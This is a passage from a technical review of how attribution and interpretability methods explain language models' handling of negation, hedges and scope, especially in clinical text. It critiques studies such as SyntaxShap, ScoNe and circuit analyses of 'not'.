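Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, try to add direction by measuring each word's influence only in texts that contain the other word. When "no" cancels the finding, their formula gives "no" a score of −0.5 in the presence of "pneumonia", and "pneumonia" a score of 0 in the presence of "no". The scores differ because only "no" keeps its influence when the other word is present, and this can happen without negation. In their own example, "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present, while "surprisingly" has none when "worst" is present, even though "worst" does not negate "surprisingly".

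Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, propose another directed score, and their graphs show arrows of different strengths in the two directions between words such as "not" and "buy". But their published formula gives any two single words the same score in both directions, because it takes a weighted average of the second difference, and neither the weights nor the second difference change when the words swap places. The differences in their graphs must come from random sampling or from code that departs from the formula.

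Their score differs by giving more weight to nearly complete texts. For "never" and "impress" in the double negative, it gives +1/3, while Shapley-Taylor gives −2/3 and the older index gives 0. This may be why Lu and colleagues found a positive interaction between "not" and "buy" in a review that BERT classified as negative, while the older index gave a negative one. Each sign can be correct for the contexts that its method emphasises, so an interaction score means little unless the reader knows how the method averages over contexts.

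Sometimes the outputs don't show which word is negated. Suppose a classifier correctly treats "No fever, cough" as a cough without a fever, and the software deletes words and closes the gap. Either finding alone gives an output of 1, "no" with either finding gives 0, the two findings together give 2, and the full note gives 1. Swapping "fever" and "cough" changes none of these numbers, so Shapley-Taylor gives −2/3 to both "no" with "fever" and "no" with "cough". Any other method that treats the inputs alike will also give the two pairs equal scores. Replacing a deleted word with a placeholder may solve this, if the classifier can detect that something stood between "no" and "cough".

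Interaction scores also don't identify the kind of cue. On an output for current pneumonia, "history of pneumonia" gets 0 for the cue, 1 for the disease and −1 for the pair, the same scores as "no pneumonia". "Possible pneumonia" gets a pair score of −0.4 if the output is 0.6, and so does "no pneumonia" if the classifier handles the negation badly and outputs 0.6. Repetition alone can also give −1. If a report mentions pneumonia twice and one mention is enough for the classifier, each mention scores 1 and the pair scores −1, which keeps the total at 1.

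Separate outputs for each assertion status help with pair scores, as they did with word scores. "No" and "pneumonia" then have an interaction of +1 on the "absent" output, while "history of" and "pneumonia" have the same interaction on the "past" output. Each of these scores links two words to a status, which is nearly what NegEx returns. But this produces many scores. A thirty-word report has 435 pairs, which makes 95,700 pair scores across 55 conditions and four statuses.

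The scores still don't show which word is the operator, because the "absent" output is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, a rule that treats the two words identically. This hardly matters for "no" and "pneumonia", since any reader knows which word is the cue. It matters more when a phrase contains two cues, as in "never fails", where even the three-word score of +4 doesn't show which cue acts on the other.

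## Experiments that put negated text through attribution methods

The calculations so far used classifiers simple enough to work out by hand. Few researchers have run attribution methods on negated text in real language models, and their experiments are small. Some test the explanation by checking it against something else the researchers know about the model. Others test only the model, and the researchers then use word scores to explain why it did well or badly.

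### Sentence pairs with and without "not"

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) adapts Shapley values to explain a language model's next-word predictions. It uses only sets of words that follow the sentence's grammatical tree, rather than every possible set. The tree usually has the main verb at the top, and a set can contain a word only if it also contains every word on the levels above.

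Amara and colleagues gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, 267 pairs of short unfinished sentences that differed in a negation. In 90 pairs, the model predicted the same next word for both versions, such as "super" after both "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a". The researchers reasoned that a good explanation should rank the words similarly when the predictions agree and differently when they don't. They left out the negation words so that both rankings had the same length, then measured how similar the rankings were. The difference in similarity between the two groups of pairs was larger for SyntaxShap than for LIME, leave-one-out occlusion and two approximations of Shapley values.

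This comparison tests the explanation only against the model's output. A method that used no information about the model's workings, only a fixed ranking for each predicted word, would pass perfectly. The comparison also can't show whether any method handles "not" well, because it leaves out the score for "not".

In a smaller experiment, Amara and colleagues examined the negation word's score in 22 negated sentences where Mistral's prediction seemed to ignore the negation, such as "A father is not a" followed by "father". They expected the score to be low, but SyntaxShap ranked the negation word as the most important in more than 80% of the cases. They concluded that Mistral's reasoning differs from human reasoning and that faithful explanations may not match what people expect.

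A prediction that makes no sense after "not" can still depend on "not". "A father is not a father" could begin a sensible sentence about what fatherhood requires, so "not" may have made "father" more likely. Comparing the probability of "father" with and without "not" would be a simple check. Without that comparison, the 22 cases don't show whether the strange results came from the model or the explanation.

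### Negation inside a word

In words like "uninteresting", the negation cue is a prefix. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) asked language models whether such words contain a negation. Flan-T5-xxl, a model with 11 billion parameters, correctly classified 87% of the negated words and 98% of the others. These figures measure the model's accuracy, not that of an attribution method.

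Truong and colleagues then applied Integrated Gradients to Flan-T5's answers. Prefixes that turned a positive or neutral root negative got high scores when the model was labeling a word's sentiment. When it was detecting negation, they saw no clear pattern in the scores, even though the model usually answered correctly.

This is surprising, because detecting negation seems to be the task that depends most on the prefix. One possible reason is that the prefix alone doesn't determine whether a word is negated. "De" negates the root in "decentralize" but not in "deserve". Flan-T5 correctly classified 96% of 330 words that only look negated, so it probably combines the prefix with the rest of the word, and additive scores are bad at showing combinations. For sentiment, a model can do fairly well by treating any negative prefix as a sign of negative sentiment. Flan-T5 leaned this way, labelling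 too many neutral words as negative. The heat maps for sentiment may therefore be clearer because the model handles that task more crudely. But the evidence is a handful of selected heat maps, with no count of how often either pattern appeared.

Sometimes the negation cue doesn't have its own token. The best tokenizer in the study kept the negative prefix or suffix as a separate token in only about 75% of words. "Illogical", for example, can start with the token "ill". A heat map that scores tokens then can't give the prefix its own score. Adding a hyphen, as in "un-intended", raised the share to 97% for Flan-T5 and raised the model's accuracy on negated words from 86% to 95%. But the heat map would then explain the model's answer to the hyphenated word, which may differ from its answer to the original.

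### What a larger score for "no" shows

In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) studied CheXagent, a model that can find chest X-rays matching a text prompt. When a prompt specified no pleural effusion, the model often returned images that showed one. Vu and Sheshappanavar retrained the part of the model that processes text, using 230 images. One version learned to match each image with its own prompt rather than the prompts for other images. Another was also trained on opposite prompts, such as "effusion" and "no effusion", each paired with a matching image.

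The retrieval test used 99 prompts and 70 test images, half of which showed an effusion. Gradients were also used to calculate the negation token's share of the total attribution.

| Model | Share for the negation token | Change in retrieval accuracy on negated prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CheXagent | 0.107 | – |
| Retrained on matching prompts | 0.112 | about +10% |
| Retrained on opposites | 0.127 | nearly +15% |

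The retrieval figures measure the model's performance and suggest that it improved, although results on positive prompts were slightly worse. Vu and Sheshappanavar read the rising share as further evidence that the model understands negation better.

The share adds little to the retrieval results. The version trained on matching prompts achieved about two thirds of the total gain in retrieval but only a quarter of the rise in the share. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated measures would rank them identically one time in six. The shares also seem to come from a single negated prompt. A better check would be to calculate the share for every negated prompt and see whether retrieval is more accurate when the share is higher.

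A share of 0.127 isn't high, either. In a prompt of eight tokens, an equal split would give each one 0.125.

Even a large and consistent rise wouldn't show that the model applies "no" to the right words. In the earlier two-word example, the score for "no" was twice as strong in the classifier that ignores "pneumonia" as in the one that handles negation correctly. Training on effusions and their denials could teach CheXagent a similar shortcut, returning images of clear lungs whenever the prompt contains "no". Prompts about effusion alone wouldn't reveal this, but a prompt such as "No fracture. Large pleural effusion." would, because a model with the shortcut would return images without an effusion.

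The score for a negating word can also depend on the layer at which the software measures it. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) studies models that judge how similar two sentences are, and scores pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. In one example, "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence and contributes negatively at an intermediate layer, but this negative contribution disappears at the output layer, where 95% of all scores are positive. CheXagent likewise compares a representation of a text with one of an image, so a low score for "no" at one layer wouldn't prove that the model ignores the word.

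### "Very little positive"

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduced Grad-ELLM, an attribution method for models that generate text from left to right. It combines gradients with a measure of how much the model attends to each token. The paper illustrates the method with a long, negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive", marking the 10% of tokens that each method scored highest. Grad-ELLM selected the phrase, while other methods tended to select "positive" or words near it.

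Grad-ELLM's selection looks better because a person would choose the same phrase, which makes it more plausible. The example doesn't test whether the model relied on that phrase, and a long negative review probably contains other complaints it could have relied on. Changing "very little" to "so much" and running the model again would be a first step toward testing this.

A highlight on "positive" alone may still be correct. In a model that reads from left to right, the internal representation of "positive" can include information about the two words before it, "very little", so a high score there may mark where the model stores the meaning of the whole phrase. However, the heat map would look the same if the model had ignored "very little".

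Huang and Chan also examined an existing test of faithfulness, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how much the model's output changes. This test favours methods that give high scores to many words. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 on whether the kept words were enough to preserve the output, compared with 0.089 for the best established method. Grad-ELLM got 0.138, but it kept 62 words.

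To make the comparison fair, they raise each score *s<sub>i</sub>* to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same average share π of the *m* tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They then remove the high-scoring words, which should change the output a lot, or keep only those words, which should change it little. They repeat both tests for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

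On average, Grad-ELLM did best at the removal test with both models, Llama and Mistral. No method was clearly best at the keeping test. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. On short film reviews with one of the models, random scores beat every method at removal. The attribution methods may be poor, but the tests may be too, especially for negated text.

### Why deletion is a poor judge here

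Deleting "no" from "No evidence of pneumonia" reverses the meaning, while deleting "evidence" leaves the ungrammatical "No of pneumonia". A deletion test treats either word as important if deleting it changes the model's output. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes reliance on such unnatural inputs as the main drawback of common faithfulness tests.

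Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural the altered texts are. They erased or masked the highest-scoring words in film reviews and counted how many of the altered reviews the model gave a lower probability than 99% of the originals. For a general-purpose version of Gemma-2b, the share was 20% to 81% after erasing, depending on the attribution method, and more than 93% after masking. For a version trained on the reviews, it was under 3%. The problem seems worse for general-purpose models, which most people now use.

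They proposed a different test, in which another language model rewrites the highlighted words to reverse the prediction while keeping the text natural. The attribution method that requires the fewest rewritten words ranks best. The table shows the average share of words masked in short reviews for the trained version of Gemma, with one of three rewriting models.

| Method | Words masked |
| --- | --- |
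| Size of the gradient | 33.5% |
| Occlusion | 35.5% |
| SHAP | 44.1% |
| Random scores | 44.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were no better than random here. The ranking of methods stayed much the same across rewriting models, but changed considerably when Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh erased or masked the words instead of rewriting them.

Fluent rewriting fixes the broken text, but changing the negation cue is often still the easiest way to reverse a prediction about a negated sentence. A method that highlights every "no" and "not" without using the model should therefore do well on such sentences.

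Tests that keep only the words marked important have another problem with denied findings. A blank heat map, which keeps no words, would pass because a good classifier treats a denial much like an empty text. Huang and Chan's tests divide by the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and for an input of zeros. For a denied finding, that difference could be almost zero.

The results can also change completely from one model to another. Amara and colleagues ran a deletion test on their negation dataset, whose sentences average between five and six tokens. They kept the half of the words ranked most important and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next words fell, so a smaller drop is better.

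| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted | 0.45 | 0.26 |

Sampled Shapley values were the worst method for Mistral and nearly the best for GPT-2. They may be faithful to GPT-2 but not to Mistral. Or the test may mostly measure how each model reacts to fragments, since half of a five-word sentence is rarely a complete sentence.

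### Predicting what an edit will do

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested explanations directly and without fragments. They asked whether an explanation of one text predicts what the model does when somebody edits that text into another natural one. They didn't choose their texts for negation, but the design would suit it well.

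In one example, a model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both descriptions, which suggests that the model compared them. But the model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced either or both instances of "documentary" with "romance". A method that scored pairs of words had correctly suggested that "documentary" didn't matter much.

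Ye and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions. For each original question, they added up the scores of the relevant words, or of all the pairs containing those words, and used the total to predict how the model would respond to the edits. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Prediction based on | Yes/no comparisons | Two-step questions | Misleading sentences added |
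| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | 52% | 56% | 52.1% |
| The model's confidence | 64% | 66% | 58.3% |
| Best word scores | 72% | 76% | 67.7% |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56% | 62% | 58.6% |
| Their own method (pairs) | 84% | 78% | 70.0% |

The best pair scores beat the best word scores every time, but the evidence is thin outside the yes/no comparisons. The first two sets have only 50 original questions each, so a lead of 12 percentage points is six questions and a lead of two points is one. The cutoff for each method was chosen to give the highest accuracy on these same questions, which makes all the scores somewhat higher than they would be on new ones.

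Archipelago did worse than word scores, perhaps because it masks almost everything except the pair, which leaves a question-answering model too little text to work with. The best-performing method keeps the whole text. It gradually turns up the attention links in one layer of the network at a time and measures how the output changes. So whether scoring pairs helps depends on how the method obtains the scores.

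Reordering the paragraphs often changed the model's answer too, and Ye and colleagues say current attribution methods can't show this effect. The same limit applies to scope, which can depend on word order.

A researcher could explain a classifier's output for "No effusion. Pneumonia in the left lower lobe." and use the explanation to predict the output for "No pneumonia. Effusion in the left lower lobe." A method would get credit for highlighting "no" only if the highlight helped to predict the classifier's output.

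### Cues in and out of scope

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect. If they differ only in whether they contain "not", a model can pass the test by reacting to the word wherever it appears. *ScoNe* (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses 1,202 sets of six examples. Each example has zero, one or two negations, and each negation may or may not affect the answer.

The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The cowboy fell off a horse" doesn't imply that he fell off a racehorse, but "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" does imply that he did not fall off a racehorse. Negating the fall therefore reverses the answer. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation doesn't apply to the fall, so the sentence still doesn't imply that he fell off a racehorse.

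The table compares the accuracy of real models with that of two flawed strategies that She and colleagues describe. One ignores negation, and the other reverses the answer whenever there is exactly one negation, whatever its scope. DeBERTa is a transformer similar to BERT, and InstructGPT is an OpenAI model from 2022.

| Negations | Ignores negation | Counts negations | DeBERTa, general training | DeBERTa, also trained on single negations | InstructGPT, best prompt |
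| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 99% |
| One out of scope | 100% | 0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 97% |
| Two out of scope | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Two in scope | 100% | 100% | 91.0% | 8.9% | 89% |
| One in scope | 0% | 100% | 5.0% | 100% | 69% |
| One in, one out | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 100% | 43% |

Both flawed strategies are right on four of the six conditions, so each has an overall accuracy of 67%, and they can be told apart only by their accuracy on each condition. DeBERTa with general training behaves much like the strategy that ignores negation. After further training on single negations, it handles one negation well but fails when two are in scope. Training on ScoNe itself raises its accuracy to 100% on every condition.

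These sets were built to test models, but they could also test explanations. She and colleagues suggest using them to find out which strategy a network follows internally, which requires the causal methods in the next section. A simpler experiment would calculate word scores for a model that has learned scope and one that only counts negations, then check whether the scores reveal the difference.

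To work out the ideal result, suppose the output is 1 if the second sentence follows from the first and 0 otherwise, and the software removes only the negations, each from both sentences at once. When only one of the two cues is in scope, the table lists its score first.

| Cues | Model | Occlusion | Shapley values | Interaction of the two cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in, one out | Correct | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
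| One in, one out | Counts negations | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| Two out | Correct | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two out | Counts negations | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| Two in | Either | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2 |

Word scores do fairly well. Occlusion distinguishes the correct model from the counting model in both conditions where their behaviour differs. Shapley values distinguish them when one cue is in scope and one is out, but are all zero for both models when two cues are out of scope. A good method must also produce the "wrong" pattern for the counting model, so the experiment needs faulty models as well as correct ones.

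Models that handle negation scope correctly are easy to get. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that small models trained on ScoNe now exceed 99% on several of its parts. These high scores make ScoNe less useful for ranking trained models but more useful for testing explanations, because a researcher can be fairly sure that the model gets the scope right.

### Newer tests of negation

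The largest recent set of minimal pairs tests whether models respond to a negation, not whether they get its scope right. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", to make 105,048 examples. On questions they had first answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 60% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 48%. Models were more likely to repeat the original answer when they had been more confident in it. They may have repeated some answers because they read an odd question as a typing error. The negations are all meant to affect the answer, so a model that changed its answer whenever a negation appeared would get a perfect score.

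Asking a model to state the scope is an unreliable substitute. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ten examples and asked it to mark the scope in new sentences. It was right 76% of the time when it copied the words in the scope, 33% when it gave only the scope's last word, and never when it had to label each token with 0 or 1. The sentences were the same in each case, so the scores partly measure how well the model handles the answer format.

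*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not". A test that uses only "not" could therefore miss failures on words like "afebrile".

For medical text, *NAST* (2026) adds a useful control by including descriptions that rule out a finding without a negation cue. For example, the text can say "clear lung parenchyma" instead of "no consolidation" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). If a model handles the first phrase correctly but fails on the second, the negation cue is probably the problem. The first phrase also reveals which explanation methods appear to work only because they highlight "no".

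*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tests the model Jev on 131 statements about negation, uncertainty and other details in radiology reports. Jev classified each statement as supported by a report, contradicted by it or not addressed. It got 125 right. After the researchers corrected four items, the total was 129, including all 22 direct negations. One of the two remaining errors was a double negative, "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion", which Jev labeled as contradicting a report of an effusion. The other involved a chest report with the line "No acute osseous abnormality", meaning no new problem with the bones. Jev labeled a claim about a broken femur as contradicted by this line, although a chest X-ray doesn't show the thigh. A heat map with a strong score on "No" would be equally consistent with that error and with a correct answer about a broken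 rib.

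## How language models compute negation internally

Most word scores come from comparing a model's outputs on different inputs. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also trace how "not" affects the calculations inside it, as Zhou and colleagues did in a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream. To find out what a component does, researchers often use ablation: they disable the component and measure how the model's output changes.

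### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, for 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the positive prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the correct answer is "frog". The negated prompt replaces "indeed" with "not", which makes "dog" the correct answer. A model is right if it gives the correct word a higher score than the other.

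The tests covered six open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The last column of the table shows accuracy on negated prompts with attention disabled in the later layers.

| Model | Positive prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated prompts, late attention disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
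| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "not" shifts the scores towards "dog" by any amount. If "frog" leads by 5 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not", the model is sensitive to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

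Zhou and colleagues argue that the models' accuracy of near 50% reflects a bias towards the positive answer rather than guessing. They tested versions of OLMo 2 saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, which suggests that the model learned early to associate "amphibian" with "frog" even when the prompt contained "not".

Zhou and colleagues disabled attention by allowing each token to take information only from itself and from an empty marker at the start of the text. This is a fairly small change, because the last token of the prompt already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to those two places. In Llama, disabling attention from layer 17 of 32 onwards worked best. They conclude that some late attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) implement a shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog", which overrides a correct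 result from earlier layers.

The shortcut probably explains only part of the problem. Disabling late attention removed between 18% and 38% of each model's errors, and the best model still got 31% of the negated prompts wrong. These gains are also slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best starting layer for each model.

### How "not" combines with "amphibian"

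Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could get the right answer. In suppression, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which directly raises the scores of words like "mammal".

Either way, the model has to combine information about "not" with information about "amphibian". By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier trained on the vector at "amphibian" alone could almost always detect whether the prompt was negated, so early attention layers must already have carried information about "not" to that position.

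This doesn't show that the model has negated anything. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) trained similar classifiers on BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. Words inside the scope of "not" carried slightly more information about "not" than words outside its scope, even at the same distance from it. But other words were also easier to detect from within their own clause, so the difference may just reflect how the models share information within clauses. Zhou and colleagues also say that the vector at "amphibian" could be a simple sum of "not" and "amphibian" at this stage. A sum alone can't explain how the model gets from "not gas" to "solid".

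They next looked for the layers that carry the combined meaning to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They disabled attention at that position a few layers at a time. Llama's accuracy fell sharply when they disabled layers around 14, rose when they disabled layers around 17, because this disabled the shortcut, and changed little when they disabled much later layers. Copying in attention outputs from the positive prompt also pointed to the middle layers.

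To interpret those layers, the researchers used LogitLens, which treats a vector from inside the network as if it were the final one and lists the words it would make more or less likely. The attention output promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". When the negated concept was "Europe", the output also lowered the scores of words like "Europeans".

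Another language model then searched these lists in layers 10 to 18 for words related to the negated concept, Y, or to "not Y". It found promoted words related to "not Y" for more than 80% of the prompts and demoted words related to Y for more than 30%. Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

The two percentages do not fairly measure each mechanism's strength. Many more words fit "not in Europe" than "Europe", and a prompt counted as evidence for construction if only one of up to 90 promoted words matched. Running the same search on the positive prompts would show how many matches arise by chance. The matches peak in the same layer where disabling attention does the most damage, which is better evidence than the percentages.

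In the last step, later MLP layers turn the combined meaning into an answer. Zhou and colleagues studied these layers with sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a small number of features, ideally ones that people can interpret. After an attention layer promoted "solid" for "not gas", a feature in layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver". But Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found only 13 interpretable ones, so the evidence for this step is thin.

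### What merging means for word scores

If this account is right, something like "solid" reaches the answer position in the middle layers, and the later layers that choose "metal" respond to that combined meaning. An additive attribution still has to divide the effect between "not" and "gas", even though this division doesn't correspond to any step in the model's calculation.

Models merge the pieces of a single word in a similar way. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that early layers gather information from a word's earlier tokens into its last token. In the first two or three layers, the second token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first, and this attention then drops by up to 90%. According to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), facts about the Space Needle are concentrated at the last token of its name. A model reading "no pneumonia"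 may therefore combine the pieces of "pneumonia" and then combine the result with "no".

An occlusion score can still correctly measure how deleting "not" changes the output. But for methods that score the vectors inside the network, a high score on "gas" may be partly due to "not", as with "very little positive". In Llama, this can happen from about layer 4 onwards.

### Two opposed routes in one score

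The shortcut creates a different problem. Suppose the output is the model's score for "frog" minus its score for "dog". The middle layers contribute to this difference by processing the negation, and a late shortcut adds 4 to it whenever the text contains "amphibian".

| Text contains | Middle layers | Late shortcut | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Not" only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
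| "Amphibian" only | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Both words | −3 | 4 | 1 |

With both words, the middle layers correctly put "dog" ahead by 3, but the shortcut reverses this and the model answers "frog". The Shapley values are −2 for "not" and +3 for "amphibian". The heat map shows only the total for "amphibian", not that it combines +4 from the shortcut with −1 from the middle layers, where the word helps the right answer.

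A second model could have no shortcut but have middle layers that correct too weakly, producing the outputs 0, 0, 5 and 1 by themselves. Any score calculated only from these outputs, including scores for pairs and phrases, would be the same for both models. But disabling late attention would fix the first model's answer and not the second's.

Researchers disagree about which of these better describes real models. Yoon and colleagues traced questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" through several open models and attribute many failures to a correction that is too weak. In Gemma 3 12B, information about "not" moves first to words like "the capital of", then reaches the end of the prompt in the middle layers. There, some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which makes "Madrid" less likely. In one important head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model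 changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original one.

When Yoon and colleagues strengthened the correction by doubling the effect of negation on a selected set of neurons, the model abandoned its original answer in 41% of the failed cases. They also trained the model to correct more strongly when it was more confident of the original answer. On five benchmarks not used in this training, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%.

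The two explanations are compatible. Zhou and colleagues studied models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, while Yoon and colleagues studied ones that had. A model can also have both a weak correction and a late shortcut, and in either case the support for the original answer outweighs the effect of "not".

Yoon and colleagues also found that some neurons promote the same favoured answers whatever the original answer was. If "Paris" is the favourite, it is a correct answer to a negated question about Spain's capital but not to one about France's. Gemma changed its answer in 53% of cases when its original answer was not the favourite, and in 34% when it was. So a model could correctly answer "Paris" to the question about Spain while making little use of the word "Spain". A low importance score for "Spain" would then be faithful, even though most people would think it was wrong.

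*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of facts in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, also finds that "not" first merges with the words that state the relation, and that the models attend less to the subject, such as "Spain". By contrast, Zhou and colleagues traced "not" in their prompts to the concept it negates. Which words merge with "not" may depend on how the sentence uses it.

Telling a model to suppress a concept also doesn't erase it from the model's internal vectors. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the concept is less recoverable from those vectors than after a plain mention, but far more recoverable than when the text never mentions it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that telling models not to produce a concept could even make it temporarily more likely, and linked this to a small number of attention heads. A positive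 score for "pneumonia" in "no pneumonia" may reflect a real trace of the concept in the model, though both papers studied instructions to avoid a concept, not reports that a patient doesn't have a disease.

### Attention heads in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for the heads that matter for negation in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. They built 12,000 sentence pairs and measured how negation changes the probability of a target word *t*:

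$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

They then copied each head's output from the affirmative sentence into the negated one. The heads with the largest effects were mostly in layers 4 to 6 of 12. This is roughly the same relative depth as in Llama, where the key layer is 14 of 32.

The role of these heads is less clear, because Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive NES as a failure. If the sentence begins "Paris is the capital of" and the target is "France", the score is positive when "not" makes "France" less likely, which is how a good model should respond. Every pair in their capital-city template had a positive score, which they report as a 100% failure rate. If the targets complete true statements, this result is closer to a 100% success rate.

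The ablation results have the same problem. Disabling the heads in the negated sentence raised the score, which by the formula means that the target became less likely in that sentence. Al Mofael and colleagues interpret this as weaker sensitivity to negation. On 360 pairs from an outside benchmark, disabling the heads instead lowered the score, but only slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. The study is therefore better evidence about where negation affects GPT-2 than about how the model processes it.

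GPT-2 Small may also be too weak a model for this purpose. Tariq, Cong and colleagues found in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* that it scored close to chance on artificial logic tasks and relied on which words were present. In the much larger Gemma 2 27B, they found features that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", so at least some of that model's processing of negation isn't specific to the word "not".

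### Scope, hedges and time

For clinical notes, the most useful finding would be an internal record of scope. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) came close to finding one in *"Not" Is Not Lost in Translation*, which studied how six open models translate negated sentences. They averaged the difference between a model's vectors for negated and affirmative sentences to get a "negation direction". Adding this direction to the vectors of an affirmative English sentence made Gemma 3 4B produce a negated translation 98% of the time, and subtracting it from those of a negated sentence removed the negation 88% of the time. Directions computed from one language usually worked in the others.

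A single sparse feature worked about as well. Gemma's feature responded mainly to the negation cue, Llama's to words in the negated context, and Qwen's to both. A feature like Llama's could help show which words a model treats as negated. But Nguyen and colleagues examined only one feature per model and didn't test whether it stops responding at the end of the scope.

There is some evidence that scope is harder to isolate than cues. Yanaka and Yamamoto gave models ten examples of a task, saved the resulting internal activity as a vector, and inserted it into a prompt without examples. This restored 80% to 90% of the answers the models had got right with examples when the task was to find the cue, but between none and half when it was to find the scope, depending on the model and the answer format. The difference may partly reflect answer length, since a scope usually has several words and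 a cue has one.

Research on doubt is less developed. *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh, 2025) compared the internal vectors of three small models for certain and uncertain wording, such as "must" and "might". The distance between the vectors grew with depth, from 2.7 in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B to 32.0 in the last. Despite the title, the sentences came from a collection of persuasive claims, such as one about online privacy. The prompts also listed both wordings as options and differed only in a final "A" or "B". The vectors were measured at that letter, so some of the distance may come from the letters. Vectors also tend to get larger in later layers, which would increase the distance even if the models didn't become more sensitive to doubt.

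In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) identified "temporal heads" that help models recall facts about a particular year, such as a footballer's team in 1999. Disabling two of these heads in Llama 2 lowered the average probability of the correct answer for time-dependent facts from 29.7% to 25.6%, but barely affected recall of facts that don't change with time. The heads also responded to indirect dates, such as the year of the Athens Olympics. The study didn't test whether they help models recognise that "history of pneumonia" refers to a past illness, which is a different task from recalling a fact about a given year.

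### A different question from word scores

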